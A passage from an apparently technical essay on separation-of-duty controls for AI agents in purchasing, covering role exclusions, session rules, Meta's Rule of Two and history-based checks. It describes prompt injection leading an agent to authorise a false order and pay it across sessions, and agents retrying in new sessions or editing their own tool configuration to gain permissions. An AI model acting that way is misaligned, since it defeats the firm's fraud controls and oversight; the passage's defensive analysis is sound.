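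Fast checks of the exclusions help only if the exclusions guarantee the policy for every assignment an administrator might make later. Li and colleagues show that verifying this guarantee is coNP-complete even in nearly the simplest case, where $k = 2$ and the exclusions are between pairs of roles.

The proof translates a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables into roles. Each condition in the puzzle requires either that at least one of three variables be true or that two variables not both be true. Each variable becomes a role, which the user has if the variable is true. An at-least-one condition becomes a permission that each of the three corresponding roles contains, and a not-both condition becomes an exclusion between two roles. A solution to the puzzle is a set of roles that gives one user every permission without breaking any exclusion. Deciding whether such puzzles have a solution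 is NP-complete, so deciding whether the exclusions are safe is coNP-complete.

For policies that state directly which roles a group may not cover between them, Li and colleagues use map colouring. Each role is a dot, a line joins any two roles that exclude each other, and each user is a colour. Three users can cover all the roles exactly when three colours are enough to colour the dots without a line joining two of the same colour. This explains the table for PO-17. With only the two original exclusions, two colours are enough, so two people can do everything. After the repair, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance all exclude one another, which forms a triangle that needs three colours and therefore three people.

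**Policies that no exclusions can enforce.** Suppose $k = 3$ and two roles contain all the permissions between them. An administrator can give one role to Ana and the other to Ben. No exclusion prevents this, because each of them has only one role. Two people then hold all the permissions, which violates the policy. If no $k-1$ roles together contain all the permissions, excluding every pair of roles from each other always enforces the policy, although few firms could work under that restriction. (Roles that are senior to others don't count here, because an exclusion between a senior role and its own junior leaves the senior role with no possible members.) Checking whether such a set of $k-1$ roles exists is another set covering problem, with roles in place of users.

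For $k = 2$, the condition is that one role contains all the permissions. This is likely with agents, because a team that builds an agent to handle purchases from start to finish may well create one "procurement agent" role with all four permissions, and then no exclusion between that role and any other will separate them.

### Why hard problems are often quick in practice

These results concern the worst inputs as the problem grows, so they are of little use for predicting how long a given firm's check takes. For $k = 2$, a program only has to check whether any single user has all the permissions. For larger $k$, the time for a straightforward search grows polynomially with the number of users and roles but exponentially with $k$. Separation-of-duty rules rarely require more than a few people, so $k$ is usually small.

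For $k = 3$, the crudest method tries every pair of identities. A firm with 2,000 identities has

$$\binom{2000}{2} = 1{,}999{,}000$$

pairs, and one with 30,000 identities has 449,985,000. Each trial only combines two short lists of permissions, so an ordinary processor could get through the larger number in seconds. For $k = 4$, the counts rise to about 1.3 billion and 4.5 trillion, and brute force starts to look unattractive at the larger firm.

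With a slightly better program, the number of identities hardly matters. PO-17 involves four permissions, so an identity can have only $2^4 = 16$ different combinations of them. The program can sort the identities into 16 groups and test at most 136 cases for $k = 3$ (the 16 groups alone and the 120 pairs of different groups). Verification becomes hard only when a task has many separate permissions and the policy requires many people.

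Checking an update takes even less computation. If one agent out of 2,000 identities gains a role and $k = 3$, the program finds the permissions that agent lacks and checks whether any single other identity has them all, which takes 1,999 comparisons.

Existing software can verify exclusions too. Li and colleagues translate the task into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Solvers developed over decades handle most practical instances quickly. The translation needs one variable per role for each of $k-1$ imagined users, so the number of real users doesn't matter. This is an advantage in large organisations, such as a European bank cited by Li and colleagues that has about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. For $k = 3$, the bank would need 2,600 variables, a modest number for a solver, although size alone doesn't determine how hard a formula is to solve.

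The choice between direct checking and verified exclusions is therefore mostly practical. Li and colleagues favour direct checking for small $k$. They also note that users change roles more often than roles change permissions, so a firm that relies on exclusions repeats the computationally demanding verification less often. They find generating exclusions from the policy most promising, since this makes verification unnecessary until the roles change. They add that a firmer comparison would need data from real systems.

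### When agents change the rights

Organizations check static separation of duty when they grant access rights, such as when an employee joins or changes jobs. The equivalent events can happen many times a day for agents, because people and programs create them, connect them to new tools and give them new roles.

In ANSI's 2003 draft, the commands that assign a user to a role, make one role inherit another, or tighten an exclusion all test the exclusions first, but the command that grants a permission to a role does not. Suppose Ana's agent has the purchasing role, which excludes the payments role, and an engineer adds a payment tool to the purchasing role so that agents can issue refunds. If the tool can also pay invoices, the purchasing role now contains the kind of conflicting pair that Ahn and Sandhu warned about, and adding the tool did not trigger a test.

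A firm can close this gap by checking the policy itself whenever a role gains a tool. It can also make the permissions themselves mutually exclusive, an option in INCITS 494, the companion standard that ANSI's *Information Technology* (2012) summarises. Excluding permissions would also stop Kuhn's leak, since the rule would apply to the payment permission in any role that held it.

Frequent tool changes also weaken the argument for using exclusions instead of checking the policy directly, because it assumes that roles change less often than the assignments of people to them. If a team changes its agents' tools every week, it has to verify the exclusions every week too, and for $k = 2$ or 3 it would be simpler to test the policy directly after every change.

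Reassigning roles can defeat a static rule, and agents can be reassigned much faster than people. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He can pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. This is rare among people because they change jobs slowly. An agent platform that grants roles for one task at a time could create the same problem within minutes, even though short-lived rights are otherwise good practice. For example, Ana's agent authorises PO-17 under the purchasing role, gives up that role, and receives the payments role for its next task. Li and colleagues suggest closing or removing open orders before reassigning the permission, or keeping a history of them. However, the main attraction of a static rule is that it doesn't need a history.

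Old sessions can cause a similar overlap. When a user loses a role, the 2003 draft lets the implementer decide whether to end sessions that are using that role or wait for them to finish. If an administrator replaces an agent's purchasing role with the payments role, an agent that runs for hours could still have the purchasing role active in an old session while it uses the payments role in a new one.

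Li and colleagues assume that permissions are unrelated, so that having one never implies having another. This is roughly true for a purchasing clerk, but an agent that can edit its own tool configuration can give itself other permissions, as with QuickPay. A general-purpose tool such as a shell may also carry permissions that nobody listed. A static check of the written list will then pass an agent that has more permissions than the list shows.

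Finally, the check has to combine the permissions of all the identities that belong to one accountable party, or Ana could give the purchasing role to one agent and the payments role to another. Combining them also shrinks the search. If 2,000 employees are accountable for 30,000 agents and other identities, the $k = 3$ search drops from 449,985,000 pairs back to 1,999,000.

### Whether to keep it as a first barrier

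Supporters of the static rule can point out that it requires no record of past orders and no trust in whichever model the firm currently uses. A reviewer can also test the rule before any agent starts, when the only consequence of a mistake is a refused assignment.

Critics can object that the rule forbids too much. Like triples that cover all purchase orders, it stops Ana's agents from paying even for Ben's orders. An agent bought to clear a backlog from start to finish has to stop after the first step and wait for somebody else's agent. The problem is worst for small firms, since a strict division among three employees may leave nobody to cover an absence. Kuhn accepted that some organisations are too small to divide permissions rigidly. He suggested that they apply the exclusion within a session instead (the dynamic rule) and use audits to find violations afterwards.

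The usual response to such complaints is to loosen the rule, which then permits too much. If the firm raises $n$ from 2 to 3 over the four single-step roles, two parties can complete PO-17. If it lets several roles share a permission for convenience, it reopens Kuhn's leak. The exclusions still pass their checks in both cases, which may reassure people more than it should.

Both complaints apply most strongly to a firm that tries to divide all four steps by role and has no other control. A narrower rule works better, such as one that forbids any accountable party that can authorise orders from also recording deliveries or authorising payments. Ana's agents could still place orders and record invoices, a combination that Li and colleagues think may be acceptable, but she would now need somebody else to record a false delivery from her fictitious supplier. Each test covers one party at a time,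 so it takes little computation even if the firm repeats it after every new agent, tool and role. A rule on role assignments is poorly suited to deciding whether Ben's agent may record the delivery on PO-17 and also pay for it, because that question concerns a single order.

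## Dynamic separation of duty: excluding roles within a session

Dynamic separation of duty relaxes the static rule for firms with too few people. Ana may hold both the purchasing and payments roles, as long as she doesn't have both active in the same session. Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate this with a shop where one employee is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. A supervisor can approve corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the employee must first drop the cashier role, which forces her to close her drawer. She therefore can't approve corrections to a drawer she is still using.

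The example works because leaving the first role also finishes the first job. But if Ana drops the purchasing role, purchase order PO-17 stays open and somebody still has to pay it.

### What happens when an agent requests another role

As in the static rule, an exclusion is a pair $(R, n)$, but the limit now applies to active roles:

$$|active(s) \cap R| < n \quad \text{for every session } s$$

Suppose $R$ = {Purchasing, Payments} and $n = 2$. Ana's agent has a session with Purchasing active and requests Payments. In ANSI's 2003 draft, a command called AddActiveRole handles the request. It succeeds only if:

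1. the user, the role and the session exist, and the session belongs to the user;
2. the user has the role, and it isn't already active in the session;
3. the active roles, together with the new one, satisfy every exclusion.

The request fails the third test because the session would have two roles from $R$. The agent keeps Purchasing and can continue ordering. The command that opens a session applies the same test to the session's initial roles. An administrator can't add an exclusion while any open session violates it.

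Under the draft, when the agent attempts a payment, the system checks only that an active role has that permission. The command for dropping a role does not check what the agent did while the role was active. Within the same session, the agent can therefore drop Purchasing, request Payments again and succeed.

### One session or all of a user's sessions

The 2001 proposal and the 2003 draft both describe the rule as limiting the roles that a user can activate "within or across a user's sessions". The next paragraph in both documents applies the limit to each "user session", and so does the formal definition. Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, reproduce that definition from the text that ANSI approved in 2004:

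$$\forall rs \in 2^{ROLES},\ n \in \mathbb{N},\ (rs, n) \in DSD \Rightarrow n \ge 2,\ |rs| \ge n, \text{ and}$$

$$\forall s \in SESSIONS,\ \forall rs \in 2^{ROLES},\ \forall role\_subset \in 2^{ROLES},\ \forall n \in \mathbb{N},\ (rs, n) \in DSD,$$

$$role\_subset \subseteq rs,\ role\_subset \subseteq session\_roles(s) \Rightarrow |role\_subset| < n.$$

Here $rs$ is the set $R$, and $session\_roles(s)$ is $active(s)$. The definition applies to each session separately and never compares two sessions of the same user. The inequality given earlier is a shorter equivalent from Li and colleagues. They also read the rule as a limit on a single session, and don't discuss the words "or across".

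The wording matters as soon as Ana opens two sessions, one with Purchasing active and one with Payments. Each has a single role from $R$, so the formal rule holds. Yet the draft defines a user's available permissions as those of the roles active across all her sessions, and by that definition Ana can order and pay at the same moment. To match the broader wording, the rule would have to combine her sessions:

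$$\Big|\,R \cap \bigcup_{s \,:\, user(s) = u} active(s)\,\Big| < n \quad \text{for every user } u$$

Later researchers have not settled on one reading either. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis*, Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar (2021) state the constraint as a limit on which roles a user can activate and don't mention sessions. A firm that buys a product with "dynamic separation of duty" can find out which version it has by opening two sessions for one user and requesting one of two conflicting roles in each.

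### PO-17 in two sessions

Even the stricter version fails on PO-17 if the sessions come one after the other:

1. Ana's agent opens a session with Purchasing active and authorises PO-17.
2. It closes the session.
3. It opens a second session with Payments active and authorises the payment on PO-17.

Ana never has more than one role from $R$ active at a time, either within a single session or across all of them. The agent's steps therefore satisfy the rule, even though the same person has both ordered and paid.

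Adding more roles to the exclusion doesn't help. Suppose each of the four steps has its own role, all four roles are in $R$, and $n = 2$. PO-17 would need four people under the static rule, but under the dynamic rule Ana's agent can activate the roles one at a time and complete the order alone, so $|D| = 1$.

Kuhn recognized the limit in 1997, claiming only "a sort of 'run-time safety condition'" within a single user session, and only under complete exclusion. Since a user can switch roles during a session, the condition restricts only what the user can do at one moment.

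A clerk can exploit the same gap by logging out and back in. The gap is more serious with agents because they can switch sessions in well under a second and may do so without any dishonest purpose. If the purchasing system refuses a role, a model trying to finish its task may close the session and retry, as it would after a lost connection.

The dynamic rule still has some value. Ferraiolo and colleagues justify it mainly by least privilege, the principle that a user should have only the permissions needed for the current job. If a message steers Ana's agent while only Purchasing is active, the agent can place a false order but can't pay for it unless the attacker's influence lasts until the agent changes roles.

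### Senior roles and sessions with a single role

Li and colleagues found that role hierarchies also weaken the dynamic rule. In their example, two roles are mutually exclusive, and each has a senior role that inherits its permissions. A user who activates both senior roles can use both sets of permissions, although neither exclusive role is active. A single "procurement manager" role above both Purchasing and Payments would have the same effect. The session would have no active role from $R$, so the count would be zero.

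In Kuhn's model this can't happen, because activating a role also activates every role below it, so nobody could activate the procurement manager role. ANSI left the choice to implementers. Li and colleagues infer from the definition of AddActiveRole that the standard counts only the requested role. They recommend activating inherited roles automatically wherever a session can have several roles.

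They also want the standard to accept systems that allow only one active role per session, such as Security-Enhanced Linux. The standard excludes these systems, although they are easier to review. With ten roles, a reviewer examines ten sets of permissions instead of up to 1,023 combinations. The default is also safer, because a combination is forbidden until somebody creates a role for it, whereas a system with multi-role sessions permits it unless somebody remembers to forbid it.

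One objection is that administrators would create very broad roles to avoid the inconvenience. Li and colleagues reply that users with many roles have just as much power, and that a single broad role is easier to notice. This argument seems good when applied to agents, since a team that adds tools and roles every week will probably forget some exclusions. It doesn't help with PO-17, where each of the two sessions had only one role anyway.

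Li and colleagues also argue that the standard should make sessions optional, so that products without them can conform. Some enterprise security products assign roles centrally and then change the permissions in other systems, where users work directly. An agent platform may likewise give Ana's agent credentials for the purchasing software and take no further part, in which case it has no point at which to apply a dynamic rule.

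### What counts as a session for an agent

A clerk's session usually lasts from login to logout, but an agent's session has no equally obvious boundary. It could be a running process, a context window (the text the model can consider at once), the lifetime of an access token (a credential the agent presents to an outside system), or a whole task.

| Session | What survives its end | Effect of restarting | Effect of running several |
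|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Files, messages and any saved conversation | The new process can take the other role | Each process can have a different role |
| Context window | Files, messages and any summary that the harness carries over | Clearing the conversation frees the agent to take the other role | One process can run several conversations with different roles |
| Access token | Everything, including the conversation | The next token can carry the other role | The agent can use both roles at once |
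| Task | Files, messages and long-term memory | A new instruction frees the agent to take the other role | Two tasks can cover the same order |

The records in the purchasing system survive in all four cases.

A **process** is the closest match to Sandhu's subject, and an operating system can enforce its boundary. But a harness may restart a process after a crash or an update, so the boundary can fall at a moment unrelated to the work. Two processes can also cooperate through a shared folder. For example, one can authorise PO-17 and leave a note, and the other can read the note and pay.

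**Context window.** If a session is one context window, ending it can remove an attacker's text from the model's input, which a token's expiry does not do. This benefit is lost if the harness starts the new session with a summary that repeats the attacker's instruction. The harness has to apply the rule because the purchasing system can't detect where one context window ends and another begins.

**Access token.** The purchasing system can check a token directly, and the service that issues tokens can refuse to put conflicting roles in one. But an agent that works for eight hours with one-hour tokens has eight sessions and keeps its memory across them. If the issuer doesn't track which tokens are still valid, the agent can also hold a purchasing token and a payments token at the same time. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a valid credential alone doesn't establish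 which actions its holder may take. A valid payments token shows that the agent may pay, but not whether it may pay for PO-17.

**The task** is the boundary closest to what the firm cares about, but somebody has to decide where a task ends. Ana can tell her agent to clear the backlog of orders on Monday and to pay outstanding invoices on Friday. Both tasks include PO-17, so the agent can use both roles on the same order. A broad definition causes the opposite problem, because an agent with 400 orders in one task can't pay for any of them, even those Ben authorised.

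A task-based rule also has to stop the agent from switching roles halfway through. One way is to count every role that the session has ever had active:

$$|ever(s) \cap R| < n \quad \text{for every session } s$$

With this change, dropping Purchasing no longer makes Payments available. This improves on the standard's rule, but $ever(s)$ is lost when the session ends. Separating duties on an order that stays open for weeks requires a record that outlasts sessions.

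How far the rule limits an attack also depends on what survives between sessions. Suppose a message steers Ana's agent into authorising a false purchase order, PO-17, and saving a note that the supplier needs payment by Friday. The agent later starts a new session in the payments role with an empty context window, reads its notes and pays. The attacker has used both roles without needing them at the same time. Deleting the notes would help, but the false order would still be in the purchasing system and would look genuine to the agent in the next session.

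### Choosing roles automatically

A clerk knows which role to activate for a job. An agent platform that starts thousands of sessions has to choose roles by program, and this is harder than it looks. Researchers call the problem the user authorization query. The platform has to find a set of roles $S$ that satisfies every exclusion and also meets these conditions:

$$required \subseteq perms(S) \subseteq allowed$$

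$$|S| \le k_r, \qquad |perms(S) \setminus required| \le k_p$$

The roles must supply every permission that the task requires and none that the firm forbids. There may be at most $k_r$ roles, and together they may include at most $k_p$ permissions that the task doesn't require.

Suppose Ana's agent has to record the invoice on PO-17 after comparing it with the order and the delivery. It needs to read orders, read deliveries and record invoices, and these four roles are available:

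| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Accounting | read orders, record invoices |
| Warehouse | read deliveries, record deliveries |
| Audit | read orders, read deliveries, read invoices |
| Payments | read orders, read deliveries, authorise payments |

Only Accounting can record invoices, so the platform needs one more role to read deliveries. An exclusion between Accounting and Warehouse rules out Warehouse. If the firm doesn't allow the agent to authorise payments in this task, Payments is ruled out too. That leaves Accounting and Audit, which include one surplus permission (reading invoices), so there would be no solution if $k_p$ were 0.

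A person can solve this by inspection with four roles, but 40 roles have about 1.1 trillion combinations. The problem is NP-hard even without exclusions, because finding a few roles that together contain every required permission is again a set cover problem.

Crampton and colleagues examined whether the query becomes manageable when some of its numbers are small. Some hard problems have an algorithm that runs in time $f(k) \cdot N^c$, where $N$ is the size of the problem, $k$ is the small number and $c$ is a constant. This time may grow quickly with $k$ but grows only moderately with $N$. They proved that such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist when $k_r$ is the small number, even without exclusions. It is also unlikely to exist when every exclusion covers just two roles and any two roles share at most one permission, even if $k_r$ and the total number of permissions outside the required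 set are both small.

They did find a faster method for cases with no exclusions and no limit on the number of roles, where only the roles with surplus permissions matter. With 300 roles, of which 12 have surplus permissions, the platform can activate the other 288 freely and test $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations of the 12. This method doesn't work with exclusions, because some of the 288 roles may conflict. Crampton and colleagues have an algorithm for a restricted version with exclusions, but it depends on advanced techniques, and they doubt that every variant that arises in practice has a reasonably fast solution.

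Small queries are still easy. A bank with 1,300 roles has 844,350 pairs to test for $k_r = 2$, which a computer can do quickly, but it has about 118 billion sets of four. A platform can first discard every role that contains a forbidden permission or none of the required ones. If a session may have only one role, as Li and colleagues would allow, the platform just tests each role in turn, but somebody must already have created a suitable one.

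The platform has to guess which permissions an agent will need, because the model chooses its tool calls as it goes. Suppose the platform adds roles one at a time and activates Warehouse when the agent first needs to read a delivery. It then has to refuse Accounting when the agent tries to record the invoice, although starting with Audit would have worked. A platform might deal with this by opening a new session whenever roles conflict, but that would automatically carry out the two-session sequence on PO-17.

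### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has the same form as a dynamic exclusion, with capabilities in place of roles. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

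In the notation above, $R = \{A, B, C\}$ and $n = 3$.

The attack in Ana's inbox is prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads changes what it does. Meta calls this a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all large language models. If any agent that reads hostile text may follow the instructions in it, it makes sense to limit what the agent could do in that case. Meta took the idea for its rule from a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger's comment on Meta's post, welcomes the rule as a hard boundary and complains that AI companies were recently still claiming that they could fix prompt injection.

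A few months before Meta published its rule, Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He was concerned about data theft, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an email or web page and the agent sends the user's data out. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar describes Meta's rule as a generalisation of Willison's warning. The main addition is changing state. The fraud on PO-17 needn't leak any data, so it could fall outside that warning, but authorising an order or a payment counts as C under Meta's rule because it changes state.

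Despite its name, the Rule of Two doesn't require two parties. A Chinese guide to agent security, *Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则*, says it is a misreading to think that two agents must approve every irreversible action. The guide adds that an agent that needs all three properties in one session needs supervision or reliable validation, and only in that case might a second person become involved.

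That exception will apply often, because many of the agents that firms want most have all three properties. Meta's own example, Email-Bot, reads new messages from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. It has all three, so under the rule it can't do its whole job unsupervised in one session.

An agent with only two of the three properties may still be unsafe, although a diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe" and only the combination of all three "Danger". An agent with A and C but no private data could follow instructions on a hostile web page and post false statements in the firm's name. An agent with B and C could pay the wrong supplier through an ordinary error. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough", and recommends mapping how data and actions move through the whole workflow,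 including every agent, tool and data source.

The properties are also harder to count than roles. A web browser gives a session both A and C, since it reads outsiders' pages and can send data out in the address it requests. A session can drop a role, but it keeps A as long as the hostile text is in the context window. The count therefore has to include every property the session has had, as in $ever(s)$.

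Sequential sessions cause the same problem here as they did with PO-17. In one session, Ana's agent reads a supplier's email and saves a summary in a shared folder, so the session has A and C. In the next, it reads the folder, consults the payment records and pays. That session has only B and C if the firm treats its own folder as trustworthy. Neither session has all three properties, but the supplier's text has reached an agent that can pay. The rule catches this only if the summary keeps a label showing that it came from an outsider, so that the second session also counts as having A.

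## Constraints on history: who has already acted on this object

The standard's dynamic rule lets Ana's agent order PO-17 in one session and pay for it in the next. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues trace this gap to the assumption that conflicts arise only while a user has both roles active. That assumption fails when a business process spans several sessions. The alternative is a rule that depends on who has already acted on PO-17. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr show that the standard role-based model can't express the best-known rule of this kind, and extend the model with a record of past executions.

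### Object-based, operational and history-based separation

Simon and Zurko define three kinds of separation that go beyond excluding roles within a session. Let $H$ be the record, a set of entries $(p, a, o)$ that each mean party $p$ performed action $a$ on object $o$. Let $T$ be the set of actions in a task, such as the four steps for a purchase order.

Object-based separation lets a party have two restricted roles, and even have both active at once, but no party may act on an object that it has acted on before. The system permits $(p, a, o)$ only if

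$$(p, a', o) \notin H \quad \text{for every action } a'$$

If Ana authorised PO-17, she can't record its invoice or pay for it, but she can pay for PO-18. Read literally, the definition also stops her from correcting a typing error in her own order.

Operational separation lets a party have several restricted roles as long as they don't add up to the whole task:

$$perms(p) \not\supseteq T$$

Ana may have the roles for orders, deliveries and invoices, but not the payments role as well. Simon and Zurko list this kind of constraint under dynamic separation, yet the formula contains neither $H$ nor $o$. It is the same condition that Kuhn stated for $k = 2$. A system can check it at entitlement time, so it has the usual faults of a static rule. Ana can't pay for PO-18, which she never touched, but she can complete the first three steps on PO-17 for her fictitious supplier.

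History-based separation combines the other two. A party's roles may cover the whole task, but the party may not perform all the actions on the same object or collection of objects:

$$\{a : (p, a, o) \in H\} \not\supseteq T$$

Ana may now hold all four roles. If she has completed three steps on PO-17, the system will not let her perform the fourth, but her work on PO-17 does not restrict what she can do on PO-18. This rule has the same weakness as the Georgia manual, because three steps were enough for her fraud.

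The definition is strict enough for a task with only two steps, such as Simon and Zurko's own example of creating an order and approving it. Under the rule they wrote for Adage, their authorisation system, a member of the approvers' team may approve an order if somebody else on the creators' team has created it. This stops people from approving their own orders or orders that don't exist yet. In a longer version, two different approvers must act, in either sequence, before anyone can ship the goods. The creator may ship them, because three people have already taken part.

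PO-17 needs a rule between "any earlier action" and "every action", and the simplest is a list of conflicting pairs of steps. Adage's code for object-based separation comes close to this. It lets a bank teller act on an object if that person has never performed an auditor's action on it, so the same person may perform two teller actions on one object. This makes the code looser than the definition it is meant to implement.

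### The formal version and its limits

Simon and Zurko wrote their definitions in English, and other researchers restated them differently. In *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models*, Jaeger and Tidswell say that operational separation holds as long as no user belongs to all the roles entitled to perform the stages of a task. Suppose that Engineering and Quality can both authorise orders, and Ana has Engineering and every role for the later steps, but not Quality. Read literally, Jaeger and Tidswell's definition is met because Ana lacks Quality, but Simon and Zurko's, which counts actions, is violated because she can perform all four.

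In *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition* (1998), Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo tried to remove this kind of ambiguity by defining many separation properties within a formal model of role-based access control and working out how they relate to one another. They also examined when policies can be combined, which matters to a firm that has one rule for purchases and another for the people who maintain the supplier list. They concluded that practical use would require new tools for administrators.

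Ahn and Sandhu criticise this formalism for leaving out role hierarchies and separation within a session, and find its first-order logic hard to understand. The formalism also can't express conflicts between particular users, such as two members of one family who shouldn't prepare and approve the same order. More fundamentally, a formula can determine what follows from "Ana has acted on PO-17", but somebody still has to decide which steps conflict and make sure that the record of her actions is right.

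### A label that holds the signatures

Nash and Poland proposed object-based separation of duty in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990). Under their rule, a user may execute a transaction on a data item only if the user is authorised for that type of transaction on that item and has executed no other transaction on it.

They argued from how offices work. Data entry clerks usually type in invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. But an officer with nothing else to do will help with a backlog of typing, and a supervisor may verify a complicated invoice. An officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself, they wrote. Restricting each job to a fixed set of transactions would prevent that kind of fraud, but it would also prevent staff from usefully covering for each other.

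Their implementation gives every object a label with one space for each type of transaction. Each space contains "not permitted", "not yet executed" or the identity of the user who carried out that transaction. When Ana asks to pay for PO-17, the system checks that her list includes payments, that the order's label allows a payment, and that her name doesn't appear in any other space. Nash and Poland report that this was simple, efficient and very effective in practice, though they give no measurements.

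Requiring a different person for each step can be too strict. PO-17 would need four people, and the firm has three. Nash and Poland had noticed a milder version of this problem that could arise at lunchtime, when the only person there who can authorise a payment may be the one who entered the invoice. They expected that staff would otherwise borrow passwords, so they let a second qualified user rerun the earlier step and replace the first user's name, much like crossing out a signature and signing again.

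This remedy is riskier with agents. If the system refuses Ana's agent a payment, the agent can ask Ben's agent to take over the earlier step, and Ben's agent may agree in a second without examining anything. The second signature is useful only if the signer rechecks the step and accepts responsibility for it.

### Transaction control expressions

Nash and Poland's label has a close relative in Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*. A transaction control expression is a list of steps attached to an object, with the role that may carry out each one. As people complete the steps, their names replace the roles, so the constraint gradually turns into a history. For PO-17 it would develop like this:

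| Step | At the start | After two steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| authorise the order | purchasing | Ana | Ana |
| record the delivery | warehouse | Ben | Ben |
| record the invoice | accounting | accounting | Chen |
| authorise the payment | payments | payments | Dina |

Every name must be different, so the process requires a fourth employee, Dina. The steps must also happen in the listed order. If Ana asks to authorise the payment after the second step, the system refuses, both because her name is already recorded and because the invoice is missing.

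The idea of history constraints comes from paperwork. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) points out that a paper form carries its own history in its signatures, while a computer usually stores a record in one place and its history in a separate audit trail. He stores the relevant part of the history in the record itself. Clark and Wilson had left such checks optional, but Sandhu thought them "not terribly difficult" because a voucher goes through a dozen steps at most.

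A bank account is harder, since it may receive thousands of debits and credits over its life. The expression can't store every transaction, and the firm wouldn't have enough clerks to assign a different one to each. Sandhu calls the voucher a transient object and the account a persistent one. He allows changes to persistent objects only as side effects of steps on transient ones. For example, a payment on PO-17 debits the firm's account, but nobody can debit the account directly. The account's expression then needs to record only who opened and closed it. For agents, this is an argument against providing a tool that edits balances directly, because such an edit wouldn't be tied to any order or covered by any list of signatures.

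Sandhu also considers steps in which a program makes the decision. He would use separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a cheque, with a rule that no programmer may modify all three. He rejects some people's argument that a single program could do all three steps, provided that its programmer didn't run it. The same reasoning applies if the firm gives each step on PO-17 to a different agent. An engineer who can rewrite the instructions for all of them can control the whole purchase without signing any step, so the record should also include changes to the agents.

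### The decision rule on a six-line log

The rule below keeps Sandhu's record on the object but replaces the requirement that every name be different with a list of conflicting steps. The rule needs a function that returns the accountable party, the person or unit to whom the firm attributes an agent's action.

```
decide(requester, step, object):
    entries = record[object]
    party = accountable_party(requester)
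    for each entry in entries:
        if entry.party == party and conflicts(entry.step, step):
            return DENY
    return PERMIT
```

The system first does an ordinary check of the requester's permissions. It should also refuse any requester or object it can't identify. When a permitted step succeeds, the system adds it to the record in a way that prevents two simultaneous requests from both being approved based on the old entries.

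Suppose that authorising the order, recording the delivery and authorising the payment all conflict with one another. Recording the invoice conflicts with none of them, because the payment program compares the invoice with the order and the delivery. The record for two orders looks like this:

| Line | Object | Step | Requester | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PO-17 | authorise the order | Ana's agent | Ana |
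| 2 | PO-18 | authorise the order | Ben's agent | Ben |
| 3 | PO-17 | record the delivery | Ben's agent | Ben |
| 4 | PO-18 | record the delivery | Chen's agent | Chen |
| 5 | PO-17 | record the invoice | Chen's agent | Chen |
| 6 | PO-18 | record the invoice | a helper that Ana's agent started | Ana |

Ana's agent now asks to pay for both orders. The rule denies the request for PO-17 because line 1 shows that Ana authorised that order. For PO-18, her only entry is line 6, where she recorded an invoice. Recording an invoice doesn't conflict with paying, so the rule permits the request. Chen can pay for PO-17, so three people are enough to complete both orders.

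Simon and Zurko's definitions give different answers on the same log:

| Rule | Ana pays for PO-17 | Ana pays for PO-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Object-based, as defined | Deny | Deny |
| Operational | Same answer for both orders, depending on her roles | Same answer for both orders, depending on her roles |
| History-based, as defined | Permit | Permit |
| Conflicting pairs | Deny | Permit |

The object-based rule is too strict on PO-18 because it blocks her on account of the invoice. On PO-17, the history-based rule is too lenient because it allows the payment, which would be only her second of the four steps.

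### What the record must be

The record must be complete, because the rule depends on something *not* having happened. If line 1 is missing, perhaps because Ana placed the order through the supplier's website, the loop finds no conflict and lets her pay for PO-17 without raising an error. In *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, Ammann and Sandhu (1992) had to extend an existing formal access model to handle this negative condition.

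The Adage rule for approvals requires positive evidence that somebody else created the order, which suggests a useful safeguard for payments. If the payment rule also required positive evidence that somebody else authorised the order, losing line 1 would lead to a refusal, because there would be no record of anyone authorising PO-17. The firm should keep the original test as well. If Ana authorises the order and Ben later authorises an amendment, Ana would pass the new test even though she authorised PO-17 herself.

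An object's history can be complete without recording every tool call. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between financial institutions. Clerks typed in the details without logging in. One officer from each of two separate teams then had to confirm the instruction, and those officers were accountable for the clerk's accuracy. Several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors widely accepted them. By the same logic, an agent that only drafts an order may not need an entry in the history, provided the people who sign the order check the draft.

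The record must also list actions in the order they happened. The loop gives the same answer whatever order the lines are in, but the firm needs to know which version of PO-17 each person signed. If Ana's agent changes the order from 10 chairs to 400 after Ben has recorded the delivery, his entry no longer matches the order. Nash and Poland would reset any step that a change invalidates to "not yet executed". That erases a name from the label, so a separate log should keep the old signature and record who made the change. Otherwise Ben could authorise the larger order again, which would remove Ana's name and let her pay for an order she had written.

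The agent must not be able to alter the record. With write access, it could delete line 1 or add a false line in Ben's name. A history that is part of the object, as in a transaction control expression, needs particular care because an agent that may edit an order's quantities must not be able to edit its signatures. The reference monitor should write each entry itself and not accept the agent's account of what it did.

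Finally, each entry needs a stable object identifier. If Ana's agent copies PO-17 into a new order, PO-23, and cancels the original, the new order covers the same goods but has an empty history. The purchasing software therefore has to issue the order numbers, link each copy to its original and never reuse a number.

### Splitting a purchase in two

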